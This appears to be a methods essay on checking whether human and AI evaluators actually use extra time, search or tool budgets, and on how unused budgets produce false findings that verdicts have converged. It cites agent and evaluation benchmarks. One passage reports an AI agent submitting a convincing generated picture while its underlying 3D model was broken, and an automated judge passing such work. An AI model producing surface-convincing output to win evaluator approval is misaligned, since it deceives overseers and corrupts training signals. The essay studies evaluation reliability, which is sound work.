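# Manipulation checks for evaluator effort: confirming that extra time, search and AI assistance are actually used

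## The budget granted and the effort spent

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a ten-page report written by an AI system is good enough to act on. Three groups of readers mark the same report acceptable or unacceptable, with time limits of 5, 15 and 60 minutes. The report is acceptable to 70% of the 5-minute readers, 55% of the 15-minute readers and 54% of the 60-minute readers. These percentages don't show how long anyone read, so the team can't conclude from them alone that reading beyond 15 minutes would change few verdicts. If the readers allowed an hour finished after 14 minutes, the team has compared two groups that each read for about 15 minutes, and it has learned nothing about the effect of reading for an hour.

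A design of this kind is an *effort-escalation study*, in which evaluators judge the same items under increasing allowances of time, tools or assistance, and researchers check whether the verdicts stop changing. The allowance can be minutes, as here, or access to a search engine or an AI assistant that criticises the report. The evaluator can also be a language model. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had two language models grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, each at low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. When the models had the official answer, changing the setting moved the average mark by at most 0.006 of full marks. Effort began to matter when Lin removed the official answer. One model's marks then differed from those the judges had agreed on with the full rubric by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

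The *granted budget* is the most time, tool use or assistance that the study allows an evaluator. *Spent effort* is the time, tool use and attention that the evaluator actually gives to the item. *Uptake* is how much spent effort rises when the granted budget rises. The granted budget is four times larger for the 60-minute readers than for the 15-minute readers, but uptake may still be close to zero. *Convergence* means that verdicts no longer change as spent effort rises. If verdicts stop changing only because spent effort has stopped rising, the result is *false convergence*.

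The same distinction applies to a language model, because a reasoning setting allows more reasoning but doesn't guarantee it. Lin gives no figures for how much reasoning the judges produced at each level. The flat marks could mean that extra reasoning changed nothing, or that a judge with an answer key to compare against did little extra reasoning. When the smaller model graded the same answer repeatedly, its marks varied about half as much at high effort as at low, which suggests the setting had some effect. This is only indirect evidence that the model reasoned more, and measuring the amount of reasoning would have been better.

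Such a count would be a *manipulation check*, a measurement that tests whether an experimental condition changed what it was meant to change. In an effort-escalation study, that is the effort evaluators spend. The team with the ten-page report could log reading time in each group and see whether readers given an hour read for longer than those given 15 minutes. Experimental psychologists disagree about how useful these checks are, but without one the team knows only how much time it allowed.

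### Why it matters whether verdicts settle

Developers use evaluators' verdicts on AI output to train systems, by rewarding the outputs that evaluators prefer, and to test them. Both uses treat the verdict as a measure of the work's quality. A verdict that another half hour of checking would overturn is a poor measure, because the system gets credit for work with flaws the evaluator had no time to find.

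*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, each with a client's brief and a professional's finished work, and had people judge whether an AI agent's version would satisfy a reasonable client equally well. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. A later update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, puts the best rate at 15.8% and includes a project in which the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, delivered a good-looking picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it should have been based on was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator who looks only at the picture could easily be satisfied, and would have to open the 3D file to discover that the picture wasn't made from it.

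The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it to match human pass rates on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. According to the Center, the gap arises because a judge that cannot reliably operate the professional software will not inspect the deliverables. Training a model on verdicts like these would reward it for producing convincing pictures.

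Settled verdicts can still be wrong, because evaluators may all lack the knowledge to see a mistake, however long they look. Convergence also differs from repeatability, which is how closely an evaluator's verdicts agree when it judges the same item again with the same effort. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an AI judge that graded 400 code changes five times with no reasoning effort and five times with a medium amount. The verdicts were steadier with no reasoning, the reverse of what Lin found for repeated grading, so a judge can be consistent while making little effort. The comparison did not cover accuracy, so it doesn't show which set of verdicts was better.

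### Five steps from the grant to the verdict

Five steps must succeed before a larger budget can change a verdict. The budget must actually be available, and the evaluator must notice it, use it, attend to what it yields, and take that into account in the verdict. The table gives one way each step can fail for time, for search and for AI assistance, using the ten-page report as the example.

| Step | Extra time | Search | AI assistance |
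|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The reader has 60 minutes by the rules and a meeting in ten | The office network blocks the search engine | The assistant cannot open the report's data files |
| Noticed | The reader misses the line about the new limit and works to the old one | The search box sits behind a tab that the reader never opens | The reader takes the assistant's icon for technical support |
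| Used | The reader submits after 6 minutes | The reader relies on memory for a date that a search would settle | The reader never asks the assistant anything |
| Attended to | The report stays on the screen while the reader answers email | The reader opens three sources and reads none of them | The reader requests a list of errors and scrolls past it |
| Bears on the verdict | The reader finds a serious error at minute 40 and keeps the mark chosen at minute 4 | The reader finds a source that contradicts the report and does not reconsider | The assistant flags a false figure and the reader dismisses the warning unchecked |

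All fifteen failures look the same in the results because none of them changes the verdict, but they need different fixes. Changing the instructions will not help a reader whose network blocks the search engine. That reader needs access to it, which would not help a reader who already opens sources but does not read them.

Evidence that evaluators took one step is also weak evidence that they took the next. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges compared pairs of texts and picked the one they thought was written by a human. Judges could expand a text to see more of it, but few did. In 92 responses the judge expanded exactly one of the two texts, and the choices in those responses differed somewhat from the rest. The researcher warns that this difference may be noise, and that a judge may have clicked only to see whether the button worked. The clicks show that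 some judges used the feature, but it is unknown whether anyone read the extra text.

Evaluators can put in effort and still not attend to what matters. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who scored chatbot answers over several rounds relied on surface cues, such as length and the number of references, and merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. An evaluator can spend time counting a report's references without checking whether the cited works support its claims, and a longer time allowance does not by itself lead them to check.

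Whether the extra work had any bearing on the verdict is the hardest of the five to judge from outside. A reader who finds an error at minute 40, weighs it and decides that the report is still acceptable has done nothing wrong. The check fails when the verdict would have stayed the same whatever the extra work turned up. A researcher cannot tell these two cases apart from one unchanged verdict.

### Ceilings, minimums, targets and delays

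"Sixty minutes" can mean four different things in a study. It can be a *ceiling*, the most time an evaluator may spend, or a *minimum*, the least. It can be a *target*, an amount to aim for, which encourages hasty evaluators to slow down and slow ones to speed up. It can also be a *forced delay*, where the software keeps the submit button inactive until the time has passed, so evaluators can't submit early as they could by ignoring a minimum.

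These four differ in how they can affect the effort spent. A ceiling can reduce effort but cannot directly raise it. All three allowances in the opening example were ceilings, so the 5-minute limit very likely stopped some readers who wanted to go on, while the 60-minute limit left everyone free to leave at minute 6. A minimum or a target is a request for more time. A delay ensures that the time passes, but the reader may spend it on something else, and none of the four guarantees attention.

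A budget is *binding* for an evaluator who uses all of it, since a larger one could change what that evaluator does. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models from preferences, required its evaluators to finish each response within two minutes, with the stated aim of imitating users who make quick judgements. The tight limit suits that aim, but the resulting judgements would be poor evidence of what careful readers think.

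Mazeika and colleagues set what they call a soft maximum of 20 minutes for comparing an AI agent's work with the professional's, and 30 minutes for comparing the work of two AI agents, which involves more files. Preliminary testing had suggested that these limits were long enough for nearly all projects. Evaluators were told to stop and fail a project as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. The paper reports that evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on the 20-minute comparisons and 17.4 minutes on the 30-minute ones, and that a small number of evaluations ran over the limit.

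In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged AI-written legal work at three intended levels of quality. On some tasks they scored each piece against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and on others they chose the better of two pieces. The instructions asked them to try not to exceed 20 minutes per evaluation, "even if you feel like more time is necessary". Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which the lawyers could skim or search. The paper also reports the time spent, which was far below the 20-minute limit.

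| Study and type of judgement | Ceiling | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues: AI work against a professional's | 20 minutes | 11.4 minutes (mean) |
| Mazeika and colleagues: two AI deliverables | 30 minutes | 17.4 minutes (mean) |
| Yang and colleagues: scoring against a rubric | 20 minutes | 4.73 minutes (median) |
| Yang and colleagues: choosing between two pieces | 20 minutes | 1.92 minutes (median) |

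In both studies, the typical evaluation ended before the time limit. Neither study varied the limit, so these are not effort-escalation studies, but the times allow a guess at what a higher limit would do. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to disagree more as AI work gets better, and they suggest longer evaluation time as one remedy. But most evaluators in these studies already had time left over, so raising the limit from 20 minutes to 60 would probably do little by itself at first. It would start to matter if better work took so much longer to inspect that evaluators reached the limit, which Mazeika and colleagues think likely.

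Evaluators who leave time unused are not necessarily careless. Most of the AI work in the *Remote Labor Index* had obvious flaws, and an evaluator who finds a corrupt file after two minutes does not need the remaining eighteen. Two of the researchers rechecked a random sample of 50 projects and found no case in which the evaluators had wrongly preferred the professional's work. They also audited every verdict in the AI agent's favour. This is decent evidence that more careful evaluation would not have changed the 2025 verdicts. However, because evaluators are instructed to stop early, they can reject work quickly but must inspect it fully before accepting it. The verdict therefore partly determines the time spent, so a simple comparison of quick and slow judgements will be misleading.

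The lawyers' times are harder to interpret as favourably, because a median under two minutes for a choice between two pieces of legal work leaves little time to check either against its source documents. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved time by favouring the longer piece. They tested this by having 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again, with the weaker piece rewritten to be the longer one. The share of choices for the better piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Part of that fall may be legitimate, because a longer piece can contain more useful analysis.

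In the slower half of the completed tasks, the lawyers' choices between two pieces matched the intended order 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the faster half. With rubrics, the two halves were almost level. The lawyers decided how long to take, so the extra time may not explain the difference. Those who took longer may have differed in other ways or had different tasks.

Even logged times are an imperfect measure of effort, because they show only how long a task was open. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records from their time figures, with lengths from 30.1 to 3,244.1 minutes. The longest is about 54 hours, and presumably nobody spent that long working on one evaluation.

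### Terms for measuring and analysing effort

Researchers can check effort in several ways besides measuring time. A *process trace* is a time-stamped record of what an evaluator did, such as pages viewed, searches made or tools called. A *comprehension probe* is a question that only someone who has read or checked a given part of the material can answer reliably. For the ten-page report, it might ask which year the table on page 8 leaves out. A *planted error* is a mistake that researchers put into the material to see whether the evaluator finds it, such as a total that does not match its column. All of these can cause *reactivity*, a change in the evaluator's behaviour caused by being measured. For example, evaluators who expect a question about page 8 will read that page.

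The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference in outcome between groups as assigned, whether or not their members used what they were given. In the opening example, it is the one-point gap between the readers given 15 minutes and those given 60. The *effect among users* is the effect of extra effort on evaluators who put in more effort because they were granted a larger budget. This effect could be large even when the gap between the groups is tiny, if only a few readers stayed for the hour.

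To estimate the effect among evaluators who used the extra budget from the difference between groups, researchers assume that a larger budget affects verdicts only through the extra effort spent. This assumption, called the *exclusion restriction*, can easily fail. A reader told she has an hour for ten pages may conclude that the report is difficult or suspect, and mark it down after the same 14 minutes that everyone else took.

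## How an unused budget produces a false finding of convergence

When verdicts stay the same as the budget rises, it is tempting to conclude that they have settled. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The granted budget rose.
2. So the effort that evaluators spent rose.
3. The verdicts did not change.
4. So more effort would not change the verdicts.

The first step is safe because the researchers set the budget themselves. They also observe the third, although a small study can miss a real change. The fourth follows reasonably well from the second and third, as long as it isn't applied to amounts of effort far beyond those in the study. The second step is weak because many researchers neither control nor measure effort, and assume that people with more time will use it. If people leave the extra time unused, the unchanged verdicts may be false convergence.

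### A defect that takes 20 minutes to find

Suppose the ten-page report contains one serious defect, and readers who find the defect reject the report while the others accept it. Suppose also that a reader who has not yet found the defect has the same chance of finding it in each further minute. If readers with no time limit would take 20 minutes on average to find it, the probability that a reader finds it within *e* minutes of checking is 1 − exp(−*e*/20).

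| Time limit | Readers who find the defect if everyone uses the full time | Readers who find the defect if everyone stops by minute 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 53% | 45% |
| 60 minutes | 95% | 45% |

Researchers who got the results in the last column would report that verdicts converge at 15 minutes, although nobody in their study read for 15 minutes. Of every 100 readers given an hour, 55 accepted a defective report, and about 50 of those 55 would have rejected it if they had checked for the full hour.

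The curve levels off at minute 12 only because the readers left then. If they had all stayed until minute 30, the 60-minute group would have found the defect 78% of the time. The plateau is easy to mistake for diminishing returns because it follows a rise from 22% to 45%, which shows that time matters. Recruiting more readers would only estimate the 45% more precisely and make the wrong conclusion look firmer.

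Real readers would stop at different times. If one in ten readers in each group used all the allotted time and the rest stopped at minute 12, the 15-minute group would find the defect 46% of the time and the 60-minute group 50%, a difference that many studies are too small to detect.

A manager who is deciding whether to offer readers an hour instead of 15 minutes, and who plans to change nothing else, can correctly conclude from the flat result that the offer would make no difference. It would be a mistake to conclude that actually reading for an hour would make no difference.

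### Search agents that stopped after 14 searches

The clearest measured case comes from AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a search engine. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web searching to answer. The agent reasoned, searched or opened a page, read the result and repeated this until it gave an answer or ran out of budget. Searching and opening pages had separate limits. The researchers ran the standard agent with limits of 30, 50 and 100, without telling it what the limits were.

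| Model | Search limit | Average searches per question | Questions that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.24% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 0.79% | 12.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 0.00% | 12.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.81% | 9.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 14.22% | 9.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 2.60% | 10.0% |

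For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the search limit more than tripled, while the average number of searches rose by 3%. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points between limits of 30 and 50, and by 0.2 points between 50 and 100. The model never made 100 searches on any question, so the run with a limit of 100 does not show what 100 searches would achieve. Without the middle columns, a reader could easily conclude that 50 searches are enough and that the remaining questions are too hard for the model. According to Liu and colleagues, the agent stops because it has an answer it treats as sufficient or because it is stuck, and it has no information about the budget it leaves unused.

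The accuracy figures are also noisy. Liu and colleagues report the 12.6% as an average over three runs, with a spread of 1.2 points either way, so the 0.2-point gain is indistinguishable from zero and chance may explain part of the 1.9-point gain.

Gemini-2.5-Flash is a less clear-cut case. It made about six more searches per question when the limit went from 30 to 50, so its effort did increase, but its accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. This is some evidence that more searching of the same kind adds little, though the model might still have benefited from searching differently.

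The same researchers found an even clearer plateau on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent does tasks such as looking up and changing orders. They ran Gemini-2.5-Flash four times on each of 114 retail tasks, capping its total tool calls at 10, 30 or 50. The standard agent's results were identical at limits of 30 and 50: it succeeded in 59.0% of attempts, succeeded all four times on 26.3% of tasks, made 6.59 tool calls on average and cost 2.89 cents per task. Separate runs would be very unlikely to match exactly, so the researchers may have used one set of runs for both limits, which would be legitimate if no conversation reached 30 calls. Either way, the two limits are effectively one experimental condition.

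### Why the share at the limit tells more than the average

An agent that doesn't know its limit behaves the same under a limit of 50 as under a limit of 100 until it makes its fiftieth search. If it answers before then, the higher limit cannot affect the answer. The share of questions that reach the lower limit is therefore the largest share of answers that a higher limit could change, apart from random variation between runs. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached the limit of 50 on 0.79% of questions, or about ten questions. Doubling the limit could not have changed its accuracy by more than 0.8 points except by chance, and the researchers could have worked this out before they ran the third condition.

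Average usage can hide the questions on which a model reaches its limit. With a limit of 30 searches, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged fewer than 14 but still reached the limit on about 117 questions. With a limit of 50, nearly all of these stayed below it, but the average rose by only 0.18 searches because the other questions far outnumbered them. On τ²-bench, the average was 6.29 calls with a limit of 10. Raising the limit to 30 increased the average by only 0.3 calls but raised the success rate by 11.2 percentage points.

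The way a limit works can widen this gap. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a language model repair faulty programs under a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, the model used an average of 630, or 41%, yet the cap ended 253 of 544 runs. The software blocked any further attempt that might have exceeded the cap, so a run could end well below it. Researchers should therefore count the runs that the limit ended rather than infer the number from average spending.

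Human evaluators usually know their limit, which weakens the argument. A reader with an hour may start more slowly than a reader with 15 minutes, so the two can reach different verdicts even if both finish after 14 minutes. For people, the share at the limit is a good guide to how much a larger budget could matter, but not a strict bound.

A low share of evaluators reaching the limit shows only that a larger budget would make little difference if they kept stopping when they do now. It is easy to misread as a sign that they had all the time they needed.

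### Showing agents what they have left

If the plateau came from stopping early, changing the agent's behaviour should raise it. Liu and colleagues added a *budget tracker*, a few lines of text after each tool result that give the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. With a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. As the budget grew, the standard agent's accuracy levelled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving.

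So the model could get more out of the web than the plateau suggested. Extra searching does not explain the whole gain, though. With a limit of only 10, the agent with the tracker made 8.48 searches on average and answered 12.8% of questions correctly. This matched the accuracy of the standard agent with a limit of 100, which made 14.24 searches. Liu and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from spending the budget differently, for instance by opening more pages per search. The tracker's instructions also advise the agent on strategy, such as sending three to five varied queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this advice from the effect of knowing the budget.

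Some of the gain Liu and colleagues found with their tracker might come from adding almost any text, because they compared the tracker with no added text. In an experiment by Nabi and colleagues, a model working under a cap repaired 53.5% of programs when it had no information about the cap, 57.9% when the prompt stated the cap, and 60.7% when the prompt had a sentence of matched length that didn't mention budgets. A running countdown did no better than a neutral line of text (58.0% against 58.7%).

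An important difference between the two experiments, however, is that Nabi and colleagues set a cap tight enough to end more than 40% of the runs in which the prompt stated it. A reminder about unused budget can only help an agent that has some left. They also used a fairly small open model on short programming tasks. Their results cast doubt on announcing a budget as a general remedy, but they do not refute the explanation for why the search agents levelled off.

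The agents in both experiments solve problems rather than grade work, so the experiments are limited evidence about evaluation. A grader can issue a mark without searching, whereas a search agent has to find an answer first. Early stopping could therefore be more common among graders, but neither experiment tests this.

### Budget tests with newer models

Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and newer models may search more persistently. Liu and colleagues also tested a later model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, on 500 software repair tasks, and its results did not level off as the budget grew. With limits of 50, 60 and 70 tool calls, the standard agent resolved 36.8%, 53.2% and 63.0% of tasks. It used an average of 46.0, 50.7 and 53.6 calls, which was most of its budget at each limit.

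Nobody appears to have repeated the BrowseComp comparison with models from 2026, but several teams have varied the tool budget in other tasks. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a DeepSeek V4-Flash agent that answers questions from a database of linked facts. A limit of 10 tool calls cut the agent off on 62 of the 148 questions in the smaller test set and 118 of the 258 in the larger one. A limit of 30 cut it off on only 3 and 11. Accuracy rose steeply as the limit increased to 30, then stayed level up to 50, while the agent settled at about 11 calls per question on one set and 13 on the other.

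Accuracy thus levelled off once the limit stopped cutting the agent short, as it did for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Here the agent knew its budget from the start and received a warning when it had used about 80%, so it can't have left so much unused because it didn't know the budget was there. The researchers conclude that 30 calls are enough for these datasets. That is sound advice for anyone who runs this agent, but a more persistent agent might still benefit from the other 20.

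*EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-turn research tasks, shows a similar pattern. Success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls but barely changed at 15, and far fewer runs failed by exceeding the limit at 10 than at 5. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to poor use of evidence, which they say more tool calls do not fix. But if few runs still reached the limit at 10 calls, the agents made few additional calls when allowed 15, and the claim remains largely untested.

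*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) most directly challenges the early-stopping explanation. Its researchers had five openly available models search the scientific literature and propose research hypotheses, which three other models then scored. The average score was 6.56 with a limit of 5 calls, 6.56 with 10, 6.57 with 15 and 6.60 with 20. At the limit of 20, the models used between 21% and 38% of their calls. Despite this low usage, the researchers reject false convergence as an explanation because the models that used more of the budget did not benefit more from it. The model that used the most, mimo-v2.5, scored 0.31 lower with a limit of 20 calls than with 10, while qwen3.5-9b gained 0.45 although it made only 6.4 calls on average.

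This argument has two weaknesses. The five models differ in much more than how much they search, so comparing them cannot show what any one of them would have gained by using all 20 calls. The researchers also infer that a limit of 10 calls did not constrain any model, because average use at that limit ranged from 36% to 68%. But the BrowseComp results show that average use can be well below a limit that still ends many runs. If some of Qwen3.5-9b's runs were hitting the limit of 10, that could explain its gain, and the share of runs that reached the limit would show whether this happened.

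Even when a budget binds, raising it may not improve accuracy. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports a test on questions about accounting and audit law in which researchers doubled the maximum length of a model's response from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens. The run took 1.72 times as long, so the model did more work, but accuracy rose by only 0.21 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6. Most of the responses that ran out of space alternated between readings of a statute without choosing one. Because effort increased, this is much better evidence of convergence than a plateau with an unused budget. However, only the average was stable, not the results on individual questions. With the larger budget, the model gave a readable answer to 130 questions on which it had given none before, but failed to give one on 103 others that it had previously answered. Chance may account for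 many of these changes.

### Stopping because the work is done

The main objection is that an evaluator who stops early may simply have finished, like one who rejects a corrupt file after two minutes. On this view, an unused budget indicates real convergence, because people stop when more checking would tell them nothing new.

This is sometimes true, but the flat curve alone doesn't show when. Suppose the defect in the earlier example took 3 minutes to find on average instead of 20, and everyone still stopped by minute 12. The three groups would find it 81%, 98% and 98% of the time. The results level off at the same budget as before, but now the readers at the plateau miss almost nothing. A researcher who doesn't know how many defects there were to find can't tell this 98% plateau from the earlier 45% one.

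Early rejections are much less worrying than early acceptances, because one serious defect is enough for a rejection. Suppose that half of all reports contain a defect of the 20-minute kind. A reader who has found nothing after 12 minutes should still put the chance of a defect at 35%. After an hour, the chance is down to 5%. Researchers should therefore report the time spent on rejections and acceptances separately.

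Evaluators also stop for reasons unrelated to the report. They may be bored, they may earn a fixed fee per item and want to move on, or they may not know how much time they have. Researchers can look for signs of each.

| Reason for stopping | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|
| The matter is settled | The verdict stays the same when the evaluator, or a new one, continues checking |
| Boredom | Time per item falls during the session, even when the items come in random order |
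| Pay per item | Evaluators on an hourly rate spend longer on the same items |
| Ignorance of the allowance | Evaluators misstate the limit afterwards, and spend longer if they get a reminder |

Only the first of these observations bears directly on convergence, because a bored evaluator may still have reached the right verdict and one who enjoys the work may stop too soon. The best test is to choose some early verdicts at random, have someone continue the checking and count how many verdicts change. The choice should be random because evaluators who volunteer to continue may be the ones who already had doubts. Mazeika and colleagues did something close to this when two of them rechecked 50 randomly chosen projects, so their unused minutes are less of a concern than those of the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study.

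Asking evaluators whether they had finished is a poorer test, because they can be sincerely wrong. Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate agent that plans its search and checks each proposed answer against every condition in the question. When it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check, it got 18.7% of BrowseComp questions right. When it kept making new attempts until its budget ran out, and a language model picked the best of its answers, it got 24.6% right and averaged 87.3 searches. The second procedure also benefits from choosing among several answers, so the 5.9-point gain doesn't come from extra searching alone. Still, the result shows that the agent's approval of its own answer was a poor sign that more work wouldn't help.

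*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) describes an agent that can take up to 20 rounds to gather evidence and stops when it rates the evidence sufficient. On three sets of questions, at least 82.8% of its searches ended within five rounds. Five rounds may well be enough for most of those questions, but the agent's rating alone cannot establish that. To find out, someone would have to make it continue on a sample of questions and see whether its answers improved.

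Using the whole budget doesn't prove that an evaluator did useful work, either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports an experiment with agents whose source of information kept failing. When the researchers doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16, agents that had been told about the increase answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and succeeded no more often. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models continued to use their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. In such cases a large share of runs reach the limit and uptake looks excellent, but the unchanged results are weak evidence of what better-directed effort would find.

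### Experiments with people

Liu and colleagues raised the budget of search agents in stages and reported both the results and the effort at each stage. No experiment appears to have done this with people on long pieces of work, and the closest studies each lack part of it.

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, limited the time online workers had to judge whether a document was relevant to a search topic. The limits improved the workers' agreement with editorial judgements, which was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document. More time therefore doesn't always produce better verdicts, but judging one document's relevance in half a minute is very different from checking a ten-page report for errors.

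*More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) studied time restrictions in manual software testing. *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) later reported that testers under time pressure in that study found fewer defects in total but more per unit of time. The two groups' conditions also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not fully explain the results.

Mäntylä and colleagues then ran a better-controlled experiment in which 54 students reviewed software requirements for defects and wrote test cases. They decided against a fixed time limit because it might constrain only slower workers. Instead, they multiplied the performance points of students in the time-pressure condition by 1.8 if they finished in 5 minutes, by 1 if they took 45 minutes and by 0.2 if they took 85. The researchers checked how much time students actually used and concluded that the pressure had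 worked.

The students under pressure found more defects per minute, and the researchers found no statistically significant drop in effectiveness. This is closer to evidence of real convergence than unchanged results with no record of time, because the researchers confirmed that the time spent had changed. With so few students, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate drop. The reward for speed may also have made students concentrate harder, so those who spent fewer minutes may not have put in less effort.

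## What a manipulation check can and cannot show

A manipulation check compares the intended cause across conditions, as Mäntylä and colleagues did with their students' time. Here the intended cause is the effort spent, so the check needs a measure of effort at each budget.

Suppose readers of the ten-page report spend an average of 13 minutes when the limit is 15 minutes and 14 minutes when it is 60. They may all have read carefully, but the larger budget added only one minute of reading, less than the researchers wanted. With enough readers, that difference would still be statistically significant, so researchers should report how much effort rose as well as whether it rose.

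It is easy to confuse a manipulation check with other measurements in the same study.

| Measurement | Question it answers | Example with the ten-page report |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation check | Did the larger budget raise effort? | Average reading time with 15 minutes and with 60 |
| Attention check | Was this person paying attention at this moment? | A long question that contains an instruction to tick a particular box |
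| Outcome measure | Did the verdicts differ? | Share of readers in each group who accept the report |
| Test of mediation | Did the extra effort cause the difference in verdicts? | Whether the gap in acceptance shrinks after adjusting for reading time |

*Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes an attention check that appears to ask which sports participants play. A long paragraph above the options tells them to ignore the options and click on something else, and over 30% of participants in the original study failed to do so. *Standards for Experimental Research* (Mutz and Pemantle, 2015) warns that such questions cannot replace a manipulation check. Every reader of the ten-page report could pass an attention check and still leave at minute 14.

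Researchers draw a stronger conclusion from a mediation test than from a manipulation check, but with weaker support, because readers choose how long to stay, whereas the budget is assigned at random. Trafimow (2020), in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, recalls using mediation analysis to compare two obviously false hypotheses about planets. The analysis strongly supported the hypothesis that a planet's velocity causes its mass.

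Some experiments don't need a manipulation check. Mutz and Pemantle give the example of testing whether long messages persuade better than short ones. If one message has twice as many words as the other, the researchers have manipulated length, whether or not anyone notices. In *Manipulation in Organizational Research*, Schabram, Myers and Hardin draw a related distinction between treatments, which are of interest in themselves, and primes, which matter only because they change some state of the person. A time limit is a treatment if a manager only wants to know the effect of offering an hour, but it is closer to a prime if a researcher wants to know the effect of an hour spent reading.

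### How psychologists check in practice

In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko (2020) coded 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Researchers had created the vast majority for the study at hand without validating them first. Only a minority had a pilot test or a manipulation check. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, a later paper on experiments about control, puts the share with a check at one third. Most of the checks were single questions on which participants reported their own state.

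Roughly 42% of the manipulations rested on *face validity* alone, according to VCU News' *An untested foundation?*, an article from Chester's university. They looked as if they should work, and the researchers who used them offered no further evidence. Chester says in the article that these manipulations aren't necessarily invalid, only that nobody knows how valid they are. If an effort-escalation study doesn't record effort, the validity of its manipulation is likewise unknown.

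Many of the checks that researchers run are weak. Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, reviewed 143 experiments from the same journal's 2018 issues. About half had a check of some kind, but the reviewers rated only nine as having a genuine manipulation check. The other checks mostly tested attention or memory, or made the desired answer obvious.

### Why unchanged verdicts need a check most

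Mutz and Pemantle's main argument for checks concerns experiments that find no effect. In one of their examples, a researcher told people that many believe trade can lower prices for consumers. Support for trade did not rise, and the researcher concluded that it wasn't worth trying to convince people of this benefit. But the participants may not have believed the statement, in which case the experiment did not test the effect of believing it. Fiedler and colleagues argue on logical grounds that a prediction that changing one thing will change another presupposes that the first change took place.

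Trafimow generally opposes manipulation checks but makes an exception for experiments that find no effect, where a check can help the researcher decide whether the problem lies in the hypothesis or the manipulation. When an experiment does find an effect, the manipulation evidently did something.

A rough calculation shows how much a manipulation check can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that longer reading would change verdicts on the report and an independent 50% chance that readers will use the extra time. The study would detect a real change four times in five and never report a false one. If it finds no change, the probability that longer reading makes no difference rises from 50% to 63%. If a check also shows that readers used the extra time, the probability rises to 83%. If the check shows that they didn't, it stays at 50%, because the study has provided no evidence about longer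 reading. If the study does find a change, a check adds nothing, because in this example verdicts can change only if readers use the extra time.

Trafimow advises researchers to leave out the manipulation check when they are confident of finding an effect. Researchers who run an effort-escalation study often hope to find no effect, because they want to show that verdicts have settled, so by the same reasoning they should include the check. They have to decide before the verdicts are in, because reading times can't be recovered if the software didn't record them.

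*Show me the money* provides a more informative null result. It reports three experiments with 4,649 participants on whether reminders of money change how people think and behave. Four of the five kinds of reminder brought money to mind, but none had a consistent effect on any outcome. Ignored reminders therefore can't easily explain the null result.

*On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) questions whether checks help much even with null results. A measure may rise because of something that accompanies the intended cause, and researchers will then wrongly believe that their manipulation worked. For example, an evaluator who has an hour may leave the report open during a 30-minute phone call, which adds to the logged time without any reading. However, the objection applies only when the check succeeds. If the page was open for 14 minutes, the evaluator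 cannot have read it on that screen for 40. Even a crude log can therefore reveal an unused budget, although researchers need better evidence to show that evaluators used their budget well.

### Rival explanations

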